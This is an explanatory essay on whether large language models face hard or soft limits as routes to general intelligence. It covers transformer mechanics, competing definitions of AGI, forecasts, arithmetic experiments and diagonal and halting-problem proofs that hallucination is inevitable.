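# Hard and soft limits on large language models as routes to general intelligence

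## Language models, general intelligence and the dispute between them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine's ability to match people across most or all cognitive tasks, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Many researchers have argued that systems with a language model at their core cannot reach AGI, or cannot reach it without some part they now lack. Some cite theorems about what any program can compute, while others cite failures of reasoning, the lack of a body, the lack of learning once training ends, or shortages of text and electricity. A few of these arguments, if sound, would permanently limit every such system, while others describe an expense or a missing component.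 Some academics and executives, however, hold that AGI already exists.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. "LLM" can mean the network alone or the network together with everything engineers have built around it, and people who argue about AGI often have different thresholds in mind.

### How a language model works

When a language model receives the unfinished sentence "The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes, so it arrives at", a small program first cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model's network then runs once from input to output (a forward pass) and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The token "11" might get 0.6 and "10" might get 0.2, with all other tokens sharing the remainder. Software picks one token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This loop produces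 poems and computer programs as well as short completions like this one. If "11", ":" and "05" are separate tokens, writing the arrival time takes three passes.

The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It represents each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw information from earlier ones. Position i computes a "query" vector q_i, and each position j up to and including i supplies a "key" k_j and a "value" v_j. The dot product q_i · k_j, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each key, scores how well the query and key match. An exponential formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values v_j. In the example, the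 final "at" has to draw heavily on "9:40" and "85" and hardly at all on "the". A second operation then transforms each position's vector separately. Every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard it is to predict, and several of the proposed limits start from that fact.

The weights are the numbers that determine which queries, keys and values a model computes from a given vector. Large models have many billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they do not change in ordinary use. The model's general knowledge of trains is therefore stored in its weights, while the 9:40 departure appears only in its input text. That text has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The model loses access to the departure time if the conversation outgrows the window and the software drops the part that mentioned 9:40, or if the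 traveller opens a new conversation.

Weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, developers run the network over trillions of tokens of text and adjust the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "11" and the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is 0.51; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. A model can lower its loss on sentences like this one by learning a general procedure for adding minutes to hours or by memorizing many similar sums. Researchers still argue about how much of each a given model has done.

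Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Developers give the model the train question, let it produce many answers, score each one, and adjust the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. This method suits questions about arrival times because a program can check whether the answer is 11:05, and nobody has to supply the working.

A model's chain of thought is the working it writes out. To add an hour and 25 minutes to 9:40, for example, it might write that 9:40 plus an hour is 10:40, and that 25 minutes more makes 11:05. Each token of that text requires another forward pass and then becomes input for the next one. The model can therefore use more steps of computation on a hard problem than on an easy one, and the partial result, 10:40, stays in the text for later steps to use.

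Developers can also connect the model to tools. The surrounding software checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format, carries them out and adds the results to the context window. A calculator could do arithmetic, and a live timetable could show that today's 9:40 departure is running late, which the model could not have learned from training. An agent is the same arrangement run in a loop towards a goal. To buy a ticket, for example, it might look up connections, book a seat and save a note for a later session to load, continuing until it has the ticket.

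"LLM-based system" will mean the model together with whatever surrounds it. What surrounds the model can make a large difference to its test scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player must work out the goal without instructions. The foundation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard "harness" (the software around the model) that lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's internal reasoning state from one request to the next. Press reports compared the higher figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage, explaining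 that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a large jump. Anyone who claims that language models cannot do some task therefore has to specify which of the two set-ups the claim covers.

### What counts as general intelligence

There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out after reviewing some of the many proposals. Three definitions of AGI matter most for the argument about limits. A fourth measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which makes the amount of data it needs the key consideration.

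The most detailed definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It draws ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each domain counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% signifies AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

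| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

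These are still the latest official scores, because the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no newer model. The 57% therefore describes a system more than a year old. The table also shows that GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so nothing later models have proved could raise the score there.

On this definition, any ordinary human ability that a system lacks is a limit, even one with little commercial value, such as keeping a musical beat. The definition excludes bodily skill and specialist knowledge. The starkest gap is in long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. This domain includes the ability to learn a person's preference and apply it from then on without being prompted. If the traveller in the example mentions once that a window seat is essential, a good human assistant will remember it next month.

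Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage gets nine points from the two, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information across sessions should be called generally intelligent, and argues that long context windows and external look-up only imitate this retention. The objection affects the percentages more than the threshold, since a system with a zero in any domain cannot reach 100% anyway. But it makes "57%" a poor guide to the distance left, because the last ten points could be harder to get than all the rest.

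Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides general intelligence into ten faculties. It proposes testing systems on tasks they could not access beforehand and drawing up a "cognitive profile" of their strengths and weaknesses. An older DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", uses a different comparison group, people who are skilled at the task in question. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that this is because employers do not fill most jobs with randomly selected humans. A system that beats half of these skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks is a "competent" AGI, and one that beats 90% is an "expert" AGI. The framework's 2025 update still rated existing systems as "emerging", one level below "competent".

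Economic definitions also measure AI against skilled people. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, a weak sense of rhythm is no obstacle, but unreliability over a week-long project is a serious one, because a system that somebody has to supervise no longer counts as autonomous. High running costs can matter too. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave the economic question to others and call their own target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It is hard to tell from what OpenAI has published whether current systems meet the economic standard. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

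Others think AI is already generally intelligent. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, starts from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. It argues that current systems would have satisfied Turing because they do many of the clever things people do, across many subjects. It concludes that, given fair comparisons and no bias towards human ways of thinking, generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes this passage. If the conclusion is right, any argument that LLM-based systems cannot be generally intelligent either has a false premise or uses a stricter sense of the term. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that the comment equivocates by slipping from "general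 intelligence" to "AGI". The objection has some force, because a system can be intelligent in a general way without matching an adult in every domain of the table above.

Executives made the claim more bluntly in September 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" after the release of Astra, a model trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither defined AGI, as AGI Society observed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, made the same complaint about Huang within hours. ARC Prize, whose test had produced the most striking number, also declined to call the model AGI.

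Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* did apply a definition, which the consultancy had published a year earlier, and found that Astra just met it. Forrester's analysts conceded that what the system learns "dies with the run". This lack of lasting memory rules out AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues but not for Forrester.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The figure that sceptics cite most often is the 76% of respondents who said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. AAAI published the survey in March 2025 with a panel report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, 67% were mainly in academia and about 20% were students.

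That wording is broader than most retellings. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a question about scaling up large language models and applied the percentage to all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which themes to answer, and just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and embodiment, so the 76% is probably a share of a smaller, self-selected group. Because the question was about scaling, someone who expected a language model to reach AGI with one new component could also have answered "very unlikely" in good faith. Answers on reasoning suggest that many had something similar in mind, since 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules.

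Above all, the survey records opinions from early 2025. Live Science reported that respondents cited the absence of GPT-5 as one sign of stagnation, but GPT-5 was released later that year.

By November 2026 some prominent commentators expected advanced AI much sooner than they had before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had until recently thought superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027. He changed his forecast largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics and because he expected it to speed up AI research itself.

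Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and in the conversation said 10 to 20% over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

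The two agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that even the lower one calls for a plan. Both were forecasting AI well above the level of a well-educated adult, the standard Hendrycks and colleagues use for AGI, so a late date from Erdil does not imply a late date for AGI in that sense. The forecasts also leave the design open. An AI that outperformed every expert in 2029 might still have a language model at its core, or research might have replaced the language model with something else.

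## What makes a limit hard or soft

A limit is hard if no system of a stated kind can pass it, whatever the system's size, training data or training method. Suppose a traveller's random six-character booking code has dropped out of the context window and the software has kept no notes. Any language model could then only guess the code, because neither its input nor its weights contain it. A longer window or a file of notes would solve the problem, so a limit that is hard for one kind of system can be easy to overcome with a small addition to the same model.

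A limit is conditional if its proof rests on an unproved assumption. Many results in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If that assumption is false, those proofs fail, although the limits might still hold for other reasons.

A limit is soft if more resources, better engineering or an added component can reduce or remove it. A soft limit that takes thirty years of research to remove matters more in practice than a hard limit that the model can work around with a file of notes. A limit counts as disputed if the evidence does not settle whether it is hard or soft.

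Failed tests alone cannot establish a hard limit. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked seven models to add up strings of small products such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. All seven scored 100% with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, whatever their size, and the paper infers "a hard architectural constraint". The pattern is decent evidence that size alone does not help, but it does not cover models trained differently or models that keep a running total. The same study also shows how an apparent limit can disappear. Llama 3 8B began to fail when adding 25 copies of the same number, while Claude 3.5 Haiku handled 300 copies without error because it turned the sum into a multiplication.

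### What a claim has to specify

A claim that language models cannot do something is incomplete unless it specifies the system, the resources held fixed, what counts as failure, and why general intelligence needs the ability.

The system a limit applies to could be a single forward pass, a model with a chain of thought, a model with tools and memory, or any neural network at all. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how much this choice matters. It measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without writing out any reasoning, and finds that this length has doubled about once a year. Kwa and colleagues had found that for software tasks with written reasoning, it doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. Redwood Research attributes the difference to written-out reasoning, which it says has produced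 most gains in capability since GPT-4.

Resources include the number of layers and weights, the training data, and the number of tokens the model may write. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested arithmetic in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, and capped each attempt at 10,240 tokens. Multiplication took 7,391 tokens on average, close enough to the cap that some of the failures may be attempts that were cut off before the model finished.

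Failure can mean one wrong answer anywhere, a poor average, or a success rate below some threshold. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a July 2026 blog post, quotes the evaluator METR's success rates for Claude Mythos, then the leading model, as 99% on four-minute tasks, 80% on tasks of around 3 hours, and 50% on tasks of around 17 hours. Whether Mythos "can do" a three-hour task depends on whether one failure in five is acceptable. It also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the base-7 tests, one model solved 14% of six-digit products on the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If every product had had the same 14% chance each time, 32 independent attempts would have solved around 99% of them, so some products must have been much harder for the model than others. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user also needs a way to tell which answer is right.

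One claimed proof about AGI failed because of the gap between the worst case and the typical case. It argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that it would take an unmanageable amount of computation. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) points out that the same reasoning would make learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet intractable, even though neural networks classify this standard collection well. The paper traces the error to an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed.

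People most often leave out the link between a limit and general intelligence. The July blog post lists it as a weakness that GPT-5 won the children's game Pokémon Red by training one overpowered creature. A commenter replied that expert speedrunners do the same. The blogger answered that the limitation was that GPT-5 could not use any other strategy. That is a better complaint, but it still needs a reason why a general intelligence must have several strategies. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes this link an explicit test, keeping a proposed requirement only if any general intelligence would need it and excluding traits that humans merely happen to have.

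### The comparison with people

Some arguments against machine intelligence use only premises that are also true of human brains, for example that the system is finite. Such an argument cannot show that human-level ability is impossible, because brains satisfy the premises and have the ability. It may still rule out a more ambitious goal, such as never making a mistake.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness results to language models, both alone and combined with verifiers. These results show that any consistent and sufficiently expressive formal system leaves some statements undecided. In response to the objection that humans are finite too, the paper concedes that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if modelled as a finite formal system, and says that its aim was not to show that language models are specially limited. The theorem can therefore be correct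 without preventing language models from matching people.

One way to resist the comparison is to deny that the theorem covers brains. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the argument that brains are physical, that physical systems are computable, and that a computer could therefore in principle do anything a brain does. It holds that AGI is impossible because building it would require modeling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If that is right, a limit on computable systems might not apply to people. But the argument then depends entirely on the supposed difference between brains and computers, which needs separate evidence.

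Aids such as paper make it harder to say whether a limit is hard or soft. Hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers mentally, but a patient adult can do it on paper. Companies design airliners that no individual could. Bakshi draws on Edwin Hutchins's 1995 study of ship navigation, in which the crew, instruments and procedures work out the ship's position together, and on the argument of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) that a person's thinking can extend into external objects. On this view, much of what people call human intelligence already includes tools such as paper and the help of colleagues.

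It seems fair, then, to allow a model a chain of thought if people have paper, a calculator if they have a calculator, and other models if they have colleagues. Which comparison matters depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated adult, so failing where an unaided adult also fails doesn't count against a model. OpenAI's charter compares systems with humans at economically valuable work, which people do with software and a team. A group of models that could not do what a company does would fall short of that standard, even if each model matched any one employee.

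Colleagues are the hardest aid to match. Human groups do better than individuals partly because members work in parallel and partly because they specialize in different things. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, calls it an open question how much a group built from a single language model can gain from specialization. According to the July blog post, separate instances keep converging on the same ideas. A hundred copies might all overlook an error that one of a hundred differently trained people would catch. So even if people and models both fail alone, the comparison could still show a limit on models if people gain enough from working together and models don't.

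### Multiplying twenty-digit numbers

Marcus argued in *Math is hard* that language models do not truly understand multiplication, however much data they train on, and that a 70% success rate is great for free throws in basketball but not for arithmetic. "True understanding" is difficult to test, but researchers can check the claim that language models cannot multiply twenty-digit numbers, where success means getting the exact product in nearly every case.

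In long multiplication, the digits of the two factors, counted from the right, are a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on. The total for column k is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the previous column. The last digit of that total is digit k of the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the column sums before carrying are 2×4 = 8, 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 and 1×3 = 3. The 10 leaves 0 and carries 1, which raises the 3 to 4, so the answer is 408. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers requires 400 single-digit products, and a digit in the middle of the answer depends on about half of them.

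A model that answers directly has to compute each token of the answer in one forward pass, with nowhere to write down a partial sum. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers this way. With standard training, a 2-layer model and a 12-layer model each got fewer than 1% of the products right. Both learned the digits at the ends of the answer but not the middle ones. They then trained a 2-layer model on examples with the working written out, and removed the working in stages until only the question and answer remained. That model got 100% right. It had learned to compute the digit products at earlier positions and look them up when it needed them.

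Two layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights. In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues also trained the model to predict the running sum, and it learned the task without seeing any written intermediate steps.

Other models have multiplied longer numbers. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) used the same gradual removal of steps to train GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), a 12-layer transformer multiplied pairs of fifteen-digit numbers directly. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a line. It arranges the digit products in a two-dimensional grid, where each step needs only neighbouring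 cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That network is not a transformer, so the result is only weak evidence about language models, but it does count against any such limit on neural networks in general.

As far as anyone has shown, the limit is soft for direct answers, but general-purpose models still run into it. In the tests in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), no model without extended reasoning scored above 60% on multiplication.

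Writing out the steps changes the result. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), small transformers that wrote out their working multiplied binary numbers of 8 to 11 digits with over 99.8% accuracy. Large general models took longer to become reliable. The better models in Patil and colleagues' study, all of them older or small, stayed above 50% up to eight decimal digits, but all seven models failed at fifteen, even though the marking accepted answers within half a percent. In *LLM Mental Math* (2025), the programmer sanand0 informally tested 67 models in May 2025 and found none that could multiply two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right in five attempts each. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the 2025 answer key contained a rounding error on that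 problem and it is unclear from the write-up whether the models could use tools.

*Sketchpad* (2026) ran a stricter test, fixing its method and its 220 problems in advance. The problems were sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The best of ten existing models answered 217 correctly, so it got at least 17 of the 20 longest multiplication problems right. The paper's own system, a small model that works through the problem cell by cell on a written layout, answered all 220. The original claim is now false for a model with written steps. Such calculations can still take many tokens, and the models in *Efficient numeracy* used between 5,000 and 30,000 on a single one.

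With a calculator, the model only has to copy forty digits correctly and read the result. *Sketchpad* notes that tool use is exact but "places the computation outside the network". Whether that matters depends on why general intelligence would require doing the task unaided. An educated adult also needs paper or a calculator for these numbers, so a definition based on human ability gives no reason to require the network alone to manage without them.

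### How far the word "LLM" can stretch

A sceptic could object that if defenders of language models may add a part, such as a calculator, whenever a model fails, nobody could ever confirm a limit on the models. In the extreme case, a language model might write the code for an entirely different kind of AI and hand every task to it, and someone would still call the result an LLM.

"LLM" can also be defined so narrowly that it means only the network as it stands after pretraining, which lets people credit every later success to something else. Genewein and colleagues agree that scaling up pretraining alone will not produce AGI, but they point out that standard practice has already added reinforcement learning, written reasoning, document retrieval and tools. An argument against pretraining alone therefore applies to an approach that the leading companies no longer take.

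From here on, "LLM" means a network whose main pretraining task was to predict the next token of text, whether or not it is a transformer. An LLM-based system may add generated reasoning, tools, stored notes and further training, as long as the language model still determines what the system does next. A model with a calculator qualifies because the model has to determine that the problem requires multiplication, pass on the right numbers and use the answer. A separate AI that the model wrote but that runs without it does not qualify. The *Sketchpad* system is one borderline case, because the network computes every digit and carry while conventional code controls the layout and the outer loops.

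Under this usage, LLM-based systems could still hit a limit if AGI turned out to need a central network trained in a quite different way. Adding a part to a system also does not refute a claim about the system without that part. For example, a model that has lost the booking code still cannot recall it, even if a model with a file of notes can.

### Three catalogues of limits

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), an early survey, sorted results by type of argument and marked whether each had a proof. Later catalogues cover more ground but are less strict about marking which results have proofs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists failures of language models, Genewein and colleagues list obstacles to AI progress, and Bakshi lists properties that a general intelligence would need.

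| Catalogue | Entries | What they would prevent | Status claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsin and colleagues | 5 limitations | Reliable answers | "Fundamental" |
| Genewein and colleagues | 7 bottlenecks | Mainly the step from AGI to superintelligence | Left open |
| Bakshi | 23 constraints | General intelligence | Provisional |

Mohsin and colleagues describe five limitations as fundamental: false statements ("hallucination"), poor use of long contexts, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval of documents, and poor integration of images with text. Some of these are harder limits than others. The proofs about false statements apply to any computable model, and a model fails under them if it gets even one question wrong. Hallucination is a hard limit in that sense, and the comparison with people applies to it. The trouble with long contexts comes partly from too little training on distant positions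 in the text. Mohsin and colleagues suggest changes to training and to attention that would help, and the limit is soft to the extent that these changes work.

Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, and say it is hard to tell which of their seven bottlenecks are fundamental and which only slow progress. The seven are a shortage of data, the growing demand for money and natural resources, the possible insufficiency of neural networks, the rising difficulty of research, a possible inability to form new concepts (the "abstraction barrier"), the difficulty of evaluating superhuman systems, and a deliberate slowdown. They pair each bottleneck with developments that might counter it. A deliberate slowdown is a political choice and would not limit any system's abilities. Only the bottleneck about neural networks directly concerns reaching AGI in the first place, since large pretrained networks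 may be unable to get there even with further training, written reasoning and tools.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the present approach from "paradigm shifts". Evolutions include much longer contexts, working memory and learning that continues after training. Paradigm shifts replace the present approach, for example with a completely new architecture or optimization method. Genewein and colleagues describe a relatively broad consensus that current methods are insufficient for AGI, and they expect some evolutions to be necessary. They also think the present approach may develop fairly smoothly into AGI as researchers add components. LLM-based systems would face a soft limit if AGI required only evolutions, and a hard limit if it required replacing the language model itself. That hard limit would not apply to AI in general.

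Bakshi narrowed thirty candidates to twenty-three and examines six in full: connecting symbols to the world, causal reasoning, embodiment, cultural transmission, participation in institutions, and reasoning about incentives. Bakshi mainly argues that progress on one does not by itself bring progress on the others. Even if that is right, it would not make any of them impassable, and Bakshi does not argue that AGI is impossible. Bakshi also acknowledges that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, and that the case for necessity is weaker for embodiment and social intelligence than for causal reasoning. The choice of system is narrow in at least one way, because Bakshi excludes stored notes and other external memory and requires a model that revises its own weights as it learns. This rules out by definition one way an LLM-based system might meet the requirement.

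Bakshi specifies what would count against the thesis, which most such lists do not. One prediction is that progress in connecting symbols to the world will not carry over to causal reasoning. The prediction fails if scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within the same twelve months. A strong correlation would undermine the claim that the two are separate obstacles, but it would not show whether either is a hard limit.

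## Proofs that no program can be fully general

The strongest claim in these catalogues is that no language model can avoid false statements, whatever its size or training. Its proof uses a method that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets, and that Turing adapted in 1936 to show that no algorithm can solve some problems. Two other arguments concern general intelligence itself. The first is that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's shows human mathematicians can do things no machine can. The second is that learning to behave like a person takes an impossible amount of computation.

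### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that takes any text as input and always returns an answer after finitely many steps. They assume that every question has exactly one right answer, and they say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

This table illustrates the proof with three models and three yes-or-no questions. The first three rows show the models' answers, and the last row reverses the answers on the diagonal.

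| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **yes** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| "True" answer | no | no | yes |

If the last row gives the correct answers, model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. Each model happens to get the other two questions right, which is possible because the construction guarantees only that each model makes at least one error.

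The same trick works on an infinite table. Questions are strings of characters, so a program can list them all, shortest first. A program must also be able to list the models. One such list contains every program with a built-in time limit that grows as a power of the input's length, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group. They list each model once for every stage of its training, so further training doesn't exempt a model from the proof. The right answer to question i is then defined as anything other than model i's answer. This f is computable. To find the right answer to question 500, a program generates model 500, runs it on the question and changes the result.

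A single error per model would be a weak result, so Xu and colleagues and Mohsin and colleagues both claim infinitely many. The proof by Mohsin and colleagues contains a mistake. For question k, they reverse the answer of model number k mod (k+1), the remainder when k is divided by k+1, intending to return to each model infinitely often. But k is always smaller than k+1, so the remainder is always k, and the construction guarantees only one error per model, as in the earlier diagonal argument.

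The theorem is still true, and its proof is easy to repair. The repaired proof goes through the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so that each model comes up infinitely often. The right answer to each question is the opposite of the answer given by the model whose turn it is. Model 1 is then wrong about questions 1, 2, 4, 7 and infinitely many more, and model 2 about questions 3, 5, 8 and so on. Xu and colleagues use a different construction, which is sound. Their right answer to question i differs from the answers of all the models from 1 to i, so model 7 is wrong about question 7 and every question after it. This works for free text but not for yes-or-no questions, because the number of possible answers has to keep growing.

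Mohsin and colleagues also write, incorrectly, in the proof of their Theorem 1 that a program could list all computable models. If one could, the diagonal function f would be a computable model too and would appear on the list, say as number n. But f is built to differ from model n on question n, so it would have to differ from itself. Their theorem therefore holds only for families of models that a program can list, which is how they state it. Xu and colleagues cover every other model one at a time, using a list that contains only that model and an f constructed for it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which a single assignment of acceptable answers makes every computable model fail on infinitely many questions. The drawback is that no program could produce those answers.

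### The halting problem

In the diagonal argument, the correct answer depends on what the models answer. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop, and every such case has a definite answer that does not depend on what any language model answers.

Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof supposes that such a program, H, exists. A second program, D, could then take the text of any program P and use H to predict whether P would stop if given its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that P would stop, and stops if H predicts that P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts it will do. H is wrong about D, so no such H exists.

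Mohsin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that a language model that answers yes or no to every halting question must get infinitely many wrong, not just one. Suppose a model were wrong about only 1,000 of them. Some table contains the 1,000 correct answers, even if nobody knows what they are. A short program could check the table first and run the model on every other question. That program would always be right, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of errors.

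A model that reasons in writing or checks its own answers is still a program, so the theorem still applies to it. Outside knowledge takes a model beyond the theorem's reach only if it comes from something other than a fixed program, such as a person or a new measurement. Xu and colleagues think a database is enough, since it carries information about f that was not in the training examples. But a model with a fixed database is also a program, so it gets some other f wrong.

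Xu and colleagues also list problems on which they expect errors, and the list mixes hard limits with conditional ones. No algorithm can decide in general whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes exponentially long because there are 2ⁿ of them, about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Satisfiability is the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, and the limit on fast models for this problem depends on P ≠ NP.

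### How much these errors matter

Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so the errors must occur in the real one too. But their f need not correspond to anything people want to know. One of their theorems concerns orderings, such as a ranking of films. For any model, there is an ordering that makes it wrong about a pair outside its training data, but the proof sets the order of that pair only after the model has answered, so it implies nothing about real films. When the models come from a list, f is computable, so some program not on the list answers every question correctly, though a different f would defeat that program. The halting problem is a better example, since programmers do ask whether a loop will end. Even so, the theorem does not identify any program people care about on which a model must fail.

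A model can also make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate. Suppose that question i comes up with probability 1/2ⁱ, so that people ask question 1 half the time and question 2 a quarter of the time. There are infinitely many questions from number 21 onwards, but together they come up only about once in a million times. These are the only questions that model 21 is certain to get wrong under the construction of Xu and colleagues.

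Suzuki and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They measure a model by the probability that it gives an unacceptable answer to a randomly drawn question. They prove that, with enough training data, a suitable method can very probably bring this figure below any chosen level, whatever the right answers are and however often each question comes up. The training examples must be correct and come from the same distribution as the later questions.

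The method in their proof is a lookup table, which memorizes the training examples and returns an empty text for any other question. It works because questions beyond some length are rare under any distribution, and a large enough sample will contain nearly all the shorter ones that people ask. "Large enough" can be absurdly large, however. An alphabet of 27 characters allows about 4 × 10²⁸ texts of 20 characters, and the sample size in the proof exceeds the number of possible texts up to the chosen length. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method could do much better without assumptions about language. They do not recommend the table, and their theorem is no evidence that real models will become reliable. What it does establish is that the diagonal argument cannot explain the false statements users actually see, for which data and training methods must be responsible. (Statistical lower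 bounds on false statements do concern error rates, and they are a separate matter.)

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once it answers a question outside its training data, some ground-truth function f makes that answer wrong. This is correct but not very informative, because if f may be any function, past answers are no guide to new ones. The same is true for a person answering an unfamiliar question.

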